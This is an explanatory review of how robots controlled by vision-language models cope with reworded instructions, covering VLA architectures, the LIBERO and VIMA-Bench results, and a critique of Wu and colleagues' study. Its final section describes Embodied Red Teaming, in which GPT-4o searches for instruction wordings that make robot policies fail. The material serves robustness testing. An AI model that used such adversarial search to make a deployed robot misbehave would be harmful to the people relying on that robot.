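# Robots controlled by language models: what happens when an instruction is reworded

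## How robots are told what to do, and what counts as the same instruction

A language-controlled robot takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "turn on the stove", and moves its arm, gripper or wheeled base in response. Many such research robots now rely on large neural networks that were first trained on text and pictures from the web. People will give a robot the same request in many different wordings. Paraphrase robustness is how well the robot still does the job when the request is reworded.

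Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, illustrate the problem with the commands "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "Grab the red ball off the table". They found it puzzling that a robot could act differently on these two, because a chatbot using a similar model usually gives the same answer however the user phrases the question. The difference is less puzzling given how such robots turn words into movement and how little language their robot training contains.

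### Three designs

In one design, engineers prepare a fixed set of skills (find an object, grasp it, put it down), and a large language model (LLM) writes the plan or program that calls them. In Instruct2Act, one of the two systems that Wu and colleagues tested, the LLM writes command lines and a predefined executor runs them. Rewording the instruction can change the program, which may then contain a wrong variable name, a call to the wrong function, or an object name that matches nothing in the image. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design in which a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images as well as text, names the next step in words and a separate low-level policy carries it out. "Policy" here means any trained system that chooses the robot's next action from the camera images and the instruction.

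A second design is a policy trained on the tasks of a single simulator. VIMA, the other system in the study by Wu and colleagues, uses this design. It outputs goal poses (the positions and orientations the gripper should reach), and a fixed controller moves the gripper to them.

The third is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its builders start with a VLM already trained on web data and train it further on robot data. Early VLAs produced movements as tokens in the language model's output sequence. Newer ones pass the VLM's internal features to a separate action module, which generates continuous movements, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026).

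### One instruction, from words to movement

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA simple enough to follow from end to end. Suppose the instruction is "turn on the stove".

1. A tokenizer splits the sentence into a handful of tokens, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each.
2. A vision encoder turns the camera image into 256 vectors, one per patch of the picture. A second camera adds another 256. One more vector can carry the robot's joint angles and gripper state.
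3. The model joins all these vectors into one sequence, with empty slots for the actions, and runs the sequence through a language model of about seven billion parameters. Here the vector for "stove" can interact with the patches that show the stove. Linking a word to the object, place or movement it refers to in the scene is called grounding.
4. A small network, the action head, converts the features at the empty slots into numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper, for each of eight time steps. One pass yields 56 numbers.
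5. The robot executes all eight steps, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats with the same sentence.

Other VLAs have a larger action module. In π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, the module has about 300 million parameters, compared with roughly three billion in the VLM. It refines random noise into a stretch of movement in ten steps, which it learns to do through a technique called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated movement $x_1$ with noise $x_0$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, for a random $t$ between 0 and 1. The module learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the movement.

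The action module therefore has no direct access to the sentence. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that in π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the instruction affects the movements only through the VLM's features, and that neither model has a separate component for grounding. If "hob" produces features unlike those that "stove" produced in training, no later component checks what the word means. π0.5 can, however, first write a subtask in words (for example, turning "put away the dishes" into "pick up the plate") and then compute the movements from the subtask alone, in which case a paraphrase matters only if it changes the subtask.

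### Learning by copying

VLAs typically learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, and the system records the images, the movements and a sentence describing the task. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next stretch of demonstrated movement, $o_t$ is the images and joint positions at time $t$, and $\ell$ is the instruction. The formula has no term for understanding $\ell$, so a policy that produces the right movement without understanding the instruction scores just as well as one that understands it.

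Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on demonstrations from one robot or one set of tasks, leaves such a route open. Recording demonstrations takes labour, so an operator usually repeats one task in one fixed scene, and every recording is labelled with the same sentence. OpenVLA-OFT's fine-tuning data for one set of ten tasks contains 500 demonstrations but may have only ten distinct sentences.

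Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put the difficulty in terms of information theory. Write $v$ for the image and $a$ for the action. The information that instruction and action share, once the image is known, cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that the image leaves:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

If a scene with a closed cabinet always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the right-hand side is close to zero, and the instruction adds almost no information beyond the picture. The policy can then learn to act on the picture alone.

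Physical robots show something similar even when the task requires a choice between objects. Kim, Finn and Liang trained a two-armed robot to scoop whichever of three ingredients the instruction named, and to put whichever of three vegetables it named into a pot. The robot's policy, OpenVLA-OFT, reached for the named item about a third of the time, no better than chance, until they added a mechanism that feeds the sentence directly into the image features. They suspect that the policy had relied on incidental visual cues.

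### The LIBERO suites

Much of the evidence on paraphrase comes from one simulator, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 130 household manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm and 50 human demonstrations of each. A task counts as completed when the scene meets logical conditions such as On(bowl, plate), so the check is the same however the instruction was worded. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built LIBERO mainly to study lifelong learning, or whether a robot can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Researchers have since made it a standard test for VLAs, normally reusing the training sentences word for word.

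VLA papers mostly report four suites of ten tasks. Lian and colleagues trained one policy on all four with the instructions and another with the instructions masked out:

| Suite | What changes from task to task | Success with instruction | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | where the target bowl stands | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | which object to move | 98.8% | 99.6% |
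| LIBERO-Long | longer tasks with several steps | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | what to do with the same objects in the same places | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene belongs to a single task, so a policy can identify the task from the image alone. A high score there under reworded instructions may mean only that the policy didn't need the instruction. In contrast, the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one starting scene, and 9.8% is about what a policy would score by performing one of them regardless of the instruction.

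The ten LIBERO-Goal instructions are all short commands. Three tell the robot to put the bowl somewhere (on the plate, the stove or the top of the cabinet), and two tell it to put the wine bottle somewhere (on the rack or the top of the cabinet). The other five are to put the cream cheese in the bowl, open the cabinet's middle drawer, open its top drawer and put the bowl inside, turn on the stove, and push the plate to the front of it. Every object has exactly one name. A policy has to use the instruction to identify the task, but it can treat each instruction as a label without knowing what it means. For example, the words "turn" and "cheese" each occur in only one instruction.

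Liu and colleagues had already trained a small policy with either an encoding of the real task description or an encoding of a bare label such as "Task 5". They measured success averaged over the course of learning each new task. The label scored 0.50 and three encodings of the real description scored between 0.46 and 0.52, with no statistically significant difference. They explained this by saying that the descriptions served only to tell tasks apart. The result is weaker than it looks, because their networks were far smaller than a current VLA and they tested on LIBERO-Long, where the picture alone mostly identifies the task. It still shows that a policy can be trained on meaningful sentences without learning anything about what they mean.

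### Kinds of rewording

A paraphrase here is a different wording that asks for the same physical outcome in the same scene. The wordings below, for the original instruction "Turn on the stove", come from *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark combines changes in how the action is worded with changes in how the object is worded to get 43 types of paraphrase.

| Kind | Example |
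|---|---|
| Synonym for the object | "Turn on the hob" (also cooktop, range, cooker) |
| Synonym for the verb | "Switch on the stove" |
| Added words | "Carefully turn on the stove" |
| Changed sentence structure | "Go to the stove and turn it on" |
| Indirect request | "Could you turn on the stove?", "I need the stove turned on", "The stove is still off" |

The robotics literature uses "syntactic perturbation" loosely for all of these. Strictly, syntax is the arrangement of a sentence, which doesn't change when "hob" replaces "stove". The loose usage matters when an experiment pools several kinds of rewording. Wu and colleagues, for instance, put verb synonyms, reordering and extra description in a single category, so a fall in success in that category doesn't show which of them caused it.

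### Where a paraphrase ends

Some rewordings change the task. "Turn on the stove and put the bowl on it" adds a step. "Put it on the stove" is ambiguous in a scene with a bowl, a bottle and a packet of cream cheese. "Turn it on" is even vaguer on its own, but it is clear in the LIBERO-Goal scene because only the stove can be turned on. Ambiguity therefore depends on the objects in the scene as well as the wording. The same applies to more general words. Wulff and Cangelosi test replacements like "fruit" for "apple", which are clear with one fruit in view but ambiguous with two.

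Kim and colleagues exclude several kinds of change from LIBERO-Para. They exclude plurals because they can alter how many objects the robot should handle, modal verbs because they can shift the intent, and omissions because a four-word command has few words it can lose. Even so, it is hard to keep paraphrases from changing an instruction or making it ambiguous, and when they do, the wording is partly responsible for a robot's failure. In one of their examples, "Put the bowl on the stove" becomes "Place the container on the cooktop", but the same scene holds a wine bottle, which is also a container. Another adds "gas" to "stove", though the image may not show that the stove uses gas. Wu and colleagues offer "Place A inside B" as a minor paraphrase of "Put A to B", although "inside" rules out places that "to" allows.

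An instruction that names another object or reverses a direction, such as "the right plate" for "the left plate", counts as a different instruction. Experimenters use some of these, along with empty and nonsensical sentences, as control instructions. If the success rate on the original task stays high when the instruction is for a different task, the policy was not using the words.

### Counting failures

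The usual measure is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the robot reaches the required end state. Measuring it requires a closed-loop test, in which the robot acts and bases each new decision on the resulting scene. An open-loop test executes no actions and only compares predicted movements with recorded ones.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 98% of episodes with the original instructions and 71% with paraphrases. Its success rate drops by 27 percentage points, a relative drop of about 28% (27/98), and its failure rate rises more than fourteenfold, from 2% to 29%. A weaker policy that falls from 40% to 13% also loses 27 points, but its relative drop is 68%, and its failure rate rises by less than half, from 60% to 87%. If a paper reports "a 28% drop" without the two success rates, readers can't tell whether it means percentage points or a relative drop.

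Small tests add noise of their own. For $n$ independent episodes with true success rate $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 episodes and $p$ near one half, the standard error is 7 points, so a policy that succeeds half the time will quite often score 43% or 57%. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of 10 points, so a gap of 8 points between two wordings would be very weak evidence of a real difference. The 27-point gap above would be about four standard errors even at 50 episodes per condition. The usual LIBERO test runs 50 episodes on each of a suite's ten tasks, and with 500 episodes the standard error near one half falls to about 2 points.

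Running more episodes does not make up for testing too few wordings. If a policy always fails on "hob" and always succeeds on "cooktop", another 500 runs with "hob" will measure the failure rate for that word more precisely but provide no information about "range".

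## VIMA and Instruct2Act: synonyms and reordering in tabletop tasks

The study behind the red-ball example was an early attempt to measure how much rewording hurts a robot's performance. Wu and colleagues posted the first version in February 2024 and the fifth in March 2025. The robot systems it tested are older, and *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning* (2023) had already built a newer policy on top of VIMA. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to current robots. But the study does compare two systems that handle words in very different ways, using the same tasks and the same kinds of rewording.

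### How the two systems use the words

*VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy on 650,000 simulated demonstrations. Its instructions mix words with pictures, often using a small image of a block where a person would write "the red swirl block". A pretrained text encoder turns this mixture into vectors, and an object detector finds the objects on the table. A controller combines the two and outputs one whole move at a time, such as a pick-and-place, so a task takes only a few decisions. At the easiest test level, every instruction appeared word for word in training.

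Jiang and colleagues tested VIMA on instructions with words masked or randomly swapped, and its success rate fell only slightly, which they credited to the text encoder. But they also noted that swapping words could change the task altogether. A policy that still performs the original task after such a swap may be relying on the pictures.

*Instruct2Act* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) needs no robot training. It gives an LLM a list of available functions, some worked examples and the instruction, and the LLM writes a short Python program. The program calls one vision model to cut the camera image into candidate objects. It then calls CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, to compare each object with a phrase from the instruction, such as "the green and purple polka dot block". The robot picks up the highest-scoring object.

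The LLM thus interprets the verb and passes the description of the object to CLIP. Huang and colleagues report that the LLM "effortlessly" handled synonyms such as "spin" for "rotate". A synonym for the object is a harder test, because CLIP has to match it to the right piece of the image.

### Four tasks and four kinds of rewording

The tasks come from VIMA-Bench, the tabletop simulator that Jiang and colleagues released with VIMA:

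- **Visual Manipulation:** put a given object into a given container.
- **Scene Understanding:** find the objects with a certain texture in a pictured scene and put them into a container of a certain colour.
- **Sweep without Exceeding:** sweep objects into an area without crossing a line.
- **Pick in order then Restore:** move an object through containers in a set order, then return it to where it started.

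Wu and colleagues reworded the instructions by replacing object names with synonyms, replacing attributes such as colour and pattern with synonyms, reordering the sentence, or adding description. An early version of their paper, *On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (Wu, Xian and colleagues, 2024), gives "Place the crimson swirling block inside the violet receptacle" as the plain paraphrase of "Put the red swirl block into the purple container."

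### VIMA

These are VIMA's success rates at the easiest level, from the 2025 version:

| Wording | Visual Manipulation | Scene Understanding | Sweep | Pick in order then Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 48.0% |
| Object synonyms | 66.7% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 8.7% |
| Attribute synonyms | 66.7% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 10.7% |
| Reordering | 76.7% | 100.0% | 88.7% | 16.0% |
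| Elaboration | 66.0% | 95.3% | 88.7% | 8.7% |

Object synonyms raised VIMA's failure rate on Visual Manipulation from 1.3% to 33.3%, or from 2 failures to 50 in the 150 episodes that Wu and colleagues report per test. Success fell by more on Pick in order then Restore (39.3 points against 32.0), but VIMA already failed there 52.0% of the time, so its failure rate less than doubled, to 91.3%, after rewording.

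The drops on Sweep are 5 to 6 points, with a standard error of about 3, so they are weak evidence of any effect. Object synonyms had a real but small effect on Scene Understanding, which went from no failures to 14. Wu and colleagues suggest that VIMA's training included many tasks that depend on vision. The effect may also be small because the Scene Understanding instruction contains a picture, which could supply some of the information that other tasks give in words.

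VIMA was more sensitive to rewording when the objects were unfamiliar. In the Visual Manipulation task with objects and textures absent from training, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original wording, but only 59.3% with reordered instructions, 48.0% with object synonyms and 44.0% with attribute synonyms. The policy could evidently handle the new objects as long as the instruction kept its familiar form.

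### Instruct2Act and the floor effect

Instruct2Act started from much lower success rates on the same tasks:

| Wording | Visual Manipulation | Scene Understanding | Sweep | Pick in order then Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% | 39.6% | 20.7% | 3.4% |
| Object synonyms | 26.2% | 8.6% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Attribute synonyms | 43.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reordering | 23.9% | 20.6% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
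| Elaboration | 21.1% | 12.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

The last column shows a floor effect. A system that succeeds 3.4% of the time can lose at most 3.4 points, however badly it handles the new wording. The relative drop is 100%, but it is no more informative than the absolute drop.

The 3.4% also can't be a share of 150 episodes, since 5 successes would give 3.3% and 6 would give 4.0%. It matches 1 success in 29, and the Sweep figures of 20.7%, 10.3% and 6.9% match 6, 3 and 2 successes in 29. If Instruct2Act had only about 29 runs per test on these tasks, the apparent halving of its success rate on Sweep under object synonyms is a difference of three episodes.

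There are other reasons to distrust the baselines. On the Pick in order then Restore task, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 63.0% with text-only instructions and 85.2% when the instructions included pictures. Wu and colleagues say they changed the code to accept full sentences, which might explain some of the gap between their baseline and those results. The early version of their paper lists GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct as the LLM inside Instruct2Act and the 2025 version lists GPT-4-Turbo, yet both report identical success rates on Visual Manipulation and Scene Understanding.

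Oddly, the 3.4% baseline rises to 31.0% when the test uses new combinations of objects and textures, and to 54.2% when the objects are new. Wu and colleagues attribute the increase to the LLM's planning ability, which they think matters more in harder tasks. But Instruct2Act was never trained on any of these objects, so the "novel" ones are no newer to it than the rest. Something else about the set-up probably differed between the levels.

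At the novel-object level, baseline success is high enough for a drop to show. Object synonyms cut success on the Pick in order then Restore task from 54.2% to 8.3%, and attribute synonyms cut it to 4.2%. Reordering and elaboration cut it less, to 38.0% and 34.5%. This pattern would make sense if the difficulty is in matching descriptions to images, because the LLM can handle a new sentence structure but CLIP still has to match the new description. Visual Manipulation at the easiest level doesn't fit the pattern, because attribute synonyms lowered success by 4 points there and reordering lowered it by 24.

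### What the headline figures average

Wu and colleagues summarise their results as drops of 22.2% for VIMA and 14.6% for Instruct2Act. Both are percentage points, and both pool changes to the language with changes to the image. For VIMA, the 22.2 is the mean of three group averages:

| Group | Changes included | VIMA's average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Text-image | object synonyms, attribute synonyms, an irrelevant object added to the image | 18.7 points |
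| Text-action | reordering, elaboration | 17.8 points |
| Perception | image shifted or distorted, image quality degraded | 29.9 points |

The perception figure comes mostly from shifting or distorting the image, which lowered VIMA's performance by 53.9 points on average, while degrading the image lowered it by 6.0. A shifted image gives the robot wrong information about where things are, which has little to do with language.

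Averaged over the four tasks, VIMA's success rate fell from a baseline of 85.4% by 21.3 points under object synonyms, 20.3 under attribute synonyms, 15.0 under reordering and 20.7 under elaboration. The mean language-only drop, recomputed from the success rates, is 19.3 points.

The same calculation for Instruct2Act gives a drop of 15.0 points from a baseline of 27.8%. Instruct2Act therefore lost about 54% of its successes when instructions were reworded, compared with 23% for VIMA, even though the headline figures make Instruct2Act look more robust.

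### The worst nearby instruction

Wu and colleagues also state the problem formally. Given an instruction $\ell$ and a trained policy with parameters $\theta^*$, they define the instruction of interest as the nearby one that makes the correct actions least likely:

$$\ell_{\text{worst}} = \arg\min_{\ell' :\, d(\ell',\ell)\le\epsilon} \; \sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, \ell'; \theta^*)$$

Here $a_t$ is the correct action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the scene and $h_t$ is the history so far. The function $d$ measures the distance between two instructions, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. The choice of $d$ matters a lot. If $d$ counted changed words, "put the bottle on the stove" would be at distance one from "put the bowl on the stove", so the limit would allow an instruction for a different task.

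In the experiments, Wu and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct write the rewordings from fixed requests, rather than solving this minimisation by using the policy's probabilities to search for the worst one. A search might have found wordings that hurt performance more. The objective also only approximates failure, because a robot can often complete a task with movements other than the demonstrated ones.

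### Do errors grow with the square of the task's length?

To explain why robots should be more fragile than chatbots, Wu and colleagues borrow a standard argument from imitation learning. Suppose that in familiar situations the policy picks a wrong action with probability at most $\delta$ per step, and that a task takes $T$ steps. If the first action is wrong, the robot lands in an unfamiliar situation and might, at worst, get all $T$ steps wrong. If the first action is right, the same reasoning applies to the remaining $T-1$ steps. Writing $\Delta_T$ for the resulting total,

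$$\Delta_T \le \delta T + (1-\delta)\Delta_{T-1} \le \delta\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows as $\delta T^2$.

Wu and colleagues call this total the probability of making a mistake, but it is a bound on the expected number of mistakes. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $T = 20$ the bound is 4.2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The probability of at least one mistake is at most $\delta T$, or 0.4 in this example, so it grows at most linearly with the length of the task. In their argument, rewording affects only $\delta$, which they assume is much higher for unfamiliar inputs.

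VIMA's largest drop was on Pick in order then Restore, a task with several steps. This is only weak evidence for quadratic growth, because each step is a whole move and $T$ is perhaps three. An equal proportional loss on each move would explain most of the drop. Object synonyms reduced success on Visual Manipulation to 0.68 of its original level. If that task takes one move and Pick in order then Restore takes three, each equally affected, success should fall from 48.0% to about $48.0 \times 0.68^3 \approx 15\%$. The measured rate was 8.7%, so something else, such as having to remember the order, may also have contributed.

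Length doesn't explain the other tasks either. Visual Manipulation, which often takes a single move, lost 32 points under object synonyms, while Scene Understanding, which can require moving several objects, lost 9. The argument hardly applies to Instruct2Act, because the LLM writes the program before the robot moves. If it misinterprets the instruction, the plan is wrong from the start.

### Were the rewordings paraphrases?

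The early version includes the prompts used to generate the rewordings. For object names, GPT was asked to add redundant information or use "long, extended synonyms", but to leave colours and patterns unchanged. The sample result is "Place the vibrant crimson whirligig structure within the lavishly shaded violet receptacle." The colour words changed anyway, and a person might well be unsure which block "whirligig structure" refers to.

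The sample for attributes is worse because it adds a swirling design to the container, which the original describes only as purple. The plain paraphrase about the violet receptacle, quoted above, corresponds to the category called reordering in the 2025 version, but it changes the words and keeps the order.

These samples probably represent the 2025 results too, because Instruct2Act's figures are the same under the new labels (for example, 26.2% and 8.6% for "noun", later relabeled "entity"). If so, the four rows in the tables above do not separate object words from attribute words, or either from sentence structure.

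In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo rather than human raters to check how similar the object rewordings were to the originals. The similarity ratings were 0.993 for Visual Manipulation and 1.000 for the other three tasks.

Part of VIMA's drop may have come from losing the pictures in its instructions. Its baseline of 48.0% on Pick in order then Restore is almost the same as the 47.5% that Huang and colleagues list for VIMA with pictures in the instruction, which suggests that the original instructions included pictures, but the sample rewordings contain only words.

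VIMA's drop also changed between versions. In the early version, object rewording lowered its Visual Manipulation score from 100.0% to 82.7%, a drop of 17 points, compared with 32 in the later version. The early test allowed up to five attempts per task, which might have hidden some failures.

### The misalignment explanation

Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to misalignment between parts of the system that different teams pretrained on different data. In text-image misalignment, the model fails to connect the words for an object with the object in the picture. "Red swirl block" and an ornate description of the same block should produce similar vectors, close to the vector for the block in the image, but may not. In text-action misalignment, the system has learned rigid sentence templates, so a minor paraphrase doesn't lead to the right movement.

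This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Wu and colleagues treated both systems as black boxes, measuring success and how much the output actions changed. "Text-image" and "text-action" name the kind of edit they made. A drop after an object synonym would look the same whether VIMA had memorised its training sentences or the synonym had changed the meaning. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing a model's internal features under both wordings, as researchers have since done with newer VLAs.

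Two results in the early version don't fit the explanation well. One is a failed episode in which the original instruction said "the green and blue stripe letter R" and the paraphrase said "the letter R with green and blue stripes". The paraphrase also changed "put" to "place", but it kept nearly all the words in the object's description. Under the 2025 labels this is a text-action edit, yet VIMA picked up the wrong object and put it in the wrong place.

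The other result is for KnowNo, a planner in which an LLM reads a written description of three bowls and three blocks and chooses an action. Rewording the nouns cut its success rate to 15.3%, while plain paraphrases and elaboration lowered it only slightly. KnowNo receives no image, so a mismatch between words and image features can't have caused the drop.

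## Embodied Red Teaming: searching for wordings that fail

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) searches for instructions that make a robot fail. Wu and colleagues defined the worst nearby instruction but did not search for it. "Red teaming" means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), a VLM proposes instructions, a simulated robot tries them, and the VLM uses the failures to write more instructions like the ones that failed.

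### Average success and searched-for failure

Let $R(c)$ be a robot's success rate on wording $c$, and $P(c)$ the probability that a user chooses that wording. The robot's average success rate is then

$$\sum_c P(c)\,R(c)$$

A search looks for wordings with a low $R(c)$ and ignores $P(c)$. The average predicts how often the robot will fail in ordinary use, provided the test wordings resemble what users say. A search finds wordings that fail, but doesn't measure how often people would use them. Karnik and colleagues argue that even unusual failures matter, because users can't tell in advance which wordings to avoid. Developers can add the failing sentences to the training data. Other researchers have since used ERT's instructions to test a run-time fix.

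The two measures can be far apart for the same robot. On the CALVIN benchmark, a policy called 3D-Diffuser succeeded about 90% of the time with its training instructions but averaged 53% over all the instructions that ERT generated. Karnik and colleagues also list the lowest-scoring instruction for each of the 27 tasks. The mean of those 27 success rates is 20%, and 17 of them are below 10%.

The lowest score is also likely to be partly due to chance. Suppose ten wordings all have a true success rate of 50%, and each gets 95 trials, roughly the number used for the CALVIN rates. The lowest measured rate will be about 42% on average. This effect is too small to explain scores near zero, but it becomes serious with one trial per wording. A robot that succeeds 76% of the time will then appear to fail on about a quarter of the wordings, even if wording makes no difference.

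### LADEV, an automated test without a search

*LADEV* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a slightly earlier system, estimated a robot's average performance across paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote paraphrases of each instruction. Sentence-BERT turned the instruction and its paraphrases into vectors, and the system discarded any paraphrase whose vector was too far from the original's. Wang and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenes for each of four tasks and gave the robot one of ten paraphrases at random.

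RT-1-400k, a version of Google's RT-1 policy, picked up the object 36% of the time with the basic instruction and 22% with paraphrases. Two related policies fell from 28% to 17% and from 20% to 13%. Even the largest gap is only about 2.2 standard errors, but all three policies did worse with paraphrases. The effect of wording can't be measured on the tasks of putting one object on or in another, because none of the seven models succeeded more than 4% of the time on them with the basic instructions.

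The similarity filter is only a rough check on meaning, because two sentences that differ in one decisive word, such as "left" or "right", can still have similar vectors. ERT has no such filter.

### How the search works

1. Karnik and colleagues give GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short task name, such as "open_drawer". The prompt asks for instructions that describe the task correctly, resemble what users would say and challenge the robot.
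2. GPT-4o writes five sets of instructions. On CALVIN, each set has ten instructions per task.
3. A program converts the instructions to vectors and keeps the most varied set.
4. The robot attempts each instruction in simulation, and the simulator checks whether it completed the named task.
5. The program adds the failed instructions to the prompt as examples, and the cycle repeats.

GPT-4o's parameters stay fixed, so it learns about the robot's weaknesses only from the examples in its prompt. The prompt never includes the benchmark's original instructions. Karnik and colleagues think including them would lead GPT-4o to write sentences too similar to the robot's training data.

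They state the goal as

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_N \in F} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(c_i) - \mathrm{Div}(c_1,\dots,c_N)$$

Here $N$ is the number of instructions and $F$ is the set of feasible instructions, meaning those that describe a task the robot was trained on and can do in this scene. $\mathrm{Div}$ measures how varied the instructions are. Without this term, a search could satisfy the objective with ten near-copies of one failing sentence.

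The procedure only approximates this objective. The failure examples help lower the first term, and choosing among five sets helps increase variety. Only the prompt keeps the instructions inside $F$.

The paper's definition of variety also contains an error. The text describes $\mathrm{Div}$ as the average distance between the instructions' vectors, but the printed formula averages their similarity, so maximising it would select the least varied set. This may be only a misprint, but the results don't rule out the same mistake in the code. ERT's instructions used more varied words than the benchmark's own or simple rephrasings of them, but the vectors of all three sets were about equally spread out.

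### CALVIN: how much the search adds

CALVIN simulates a desk with a drawer, a slider, coloured blocks and two lights. Crowd workers wrote its roughly 400 instructions, about 15 for each task. 3D-Diffuser has about 200 million parameters and processes instructions with the text encoder of CLIP, the image-matching model that Instruct2Act also uses.

| Instructions | 3D-Diffuser's success rate on CALVIN |
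|---|---|
| Training instructions | about 90% |
| Simple rephrasings | 66.9% |
| ERT instructions | 53% |

For the simple rephrasings, GPT-4o reworded the benchmark's instructions without seeing the scene or the robot's failures. These rephrasings account for about 23 of the 37 points that 3D-Diffuser lost under ERT, so most of the drop needs no search at all. (Karnik and colleagues give the training figure as 92% in one place, which barely changes the proportion.)

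The search accounts for only part of the other 14 points. ERT's instructions were already harder than the rephrasings before GPT-4o received any feedback about failures, and the feedback then lowered the success rate further. Part of the difference therefore comes from giving GPT-4o a picture and a bare task name rather than existing sentences to reword.

### RLBench and template-written instructions

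The drop was much larger on RLBench, which has 18 tasks and three to six instructions per task. 3D-Diffuser fell from 79% to 3% without failure feedback. Karnik and colleagues suggest that the training language explains the larger drop. RLBench generates its instructions from fixed templates, while CALVIN's come from people, and a policy trained only on templates may not learn to handle other phrasings.

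That is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks. A proper test would be to train the same policy on the same tasks twice, once with each kind of language.

Another explanation is that many of the RLBench instructions ask for a different task from the original. In one scene with three buttons, an ERT instruction tells the robot to press green, then red, then yellow. Another asks for reverse alphabetical order, which is yellow, red, green. At most one of these can match the original instruction, so a robot that obeyed both perfectly would fail at least one. GPT-4o wrote them from only a picture and the task name "push_buttons", so it could not have known which order the benchmark required. For a cup-stacking task, it wrote "Leave one cup unstacked while stacking the other two."

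Still, 3% is very low. If a quarter of the instructions had been fair paraphrases and 3D-Diffuser had handled those at its usual rate, it would have scored about 20%. So either hardly any of the instructions were fair paraphrases, or the policy failed on nearly all of those too.

### Are the CALVIN instructions paraphrases?

The instruction "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself" scored 0% on the drawer-opening task. It describes a movement without mentioning the drawer or opening anything. A person looking at the desk could probably infer the goal, which "open the drawer" states directly.

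Karnik and colleagues use this sentence to illustrate two causes of failure, the human-centred phrase "towards yourself" and the adverb "gently". But the missing noun could equally have caused the failure. Separating these causes would require changing one feature at a time, for example by testing "gently open the drawer".

The lowest-scoring instructions for other tasks range from fair paraphrases to plain errors:

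| Task | Lowest-scoring instruction | Success rate | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the slider right | "Drag the adjustable slider all the way to the right." | 3.1% | Yes |
| Turn on the LED | "Switch on the light-emitting diode." | 16.7% | Yes |
| Turn off the LED | "Find the light source and suppress its glow." | 9.5% | Ambiguous, because the desk also has a light bulb |
| Turn off the light bulb | "... reach the button and press it to turn off the bulb." | 0.0% | Wrong control: the button works the LED, and a switch works the bulb |
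| Push a block into the drawer | "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully." | 7.3% | No |

In the last case, a robot that did exactly what it was told would count as failing, because the simulator checks only whether a block ended up in the drawer.

The first-round instructions contain similar problems. For turning on the bulb, GPT-4o wrote instructions to plug in a power cord, pull a chain or use a remote control. For rotating the blue block, it split one procedure over several lines (locate the block, grip it, rotate it, check the rotation before letting go), but ERT treats each line as a complete instruction.

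So the 53% reflects both real failures to handle rewording and unclear or mistaken instructions, in unknown proportions. The slider and LED examples are better evidence because each names the right object and outcome, and 3D-Diffuser still failed most of the time.

### The same instructions on other robots

Karnik and colleagues next gave the CALVIN instructions to GR-1, a policy pretrained on a large set of videos with language descriptions. GR-1's success rate also fell significantly, even though ERT had used only 3D-Diffuser's failures as feedback. GR-1 did better than 3D-Diffuser on the simple rephrasings, and Karnik and colleagues attribute this to its more varied training data.

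Embodied Red Teaming interprets the shared failures as a common weakness of robot models. That may be right, but any robot would fail if told to open the drawer when the task is to push a block into it. A stronger test would first have people confirm that each instruction describes the task.

Their test of OpenVLA, the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT, has fewer problems of this kind. The only task was to pick up a Coke can in the SimplerEnv simulator. With the benchmark's own instruction, "Pick the opened Coke can", OpenVLA succeeded from 76.0% of 25 starting positions. GPT-4o then wrote four new instructions for each position, again without failure feedback, and the success rate fell to 30.8% (95% confidence interval about ±3.8 points). The baseline is imprecise (standard error 8.5 points), but the 45-point drop is far too large to be noise.

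OpenVLA had lost only one point on LADEV's picking-up test, but it started from 8% there, so it had little to lose.

Most of the Coke-can instructions are recognisable paraphrases, such as "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface." A few are incomplete. OpenVLA failed on one that tells the robot to "carefully reach for the middle of the red can" but not to lift it.

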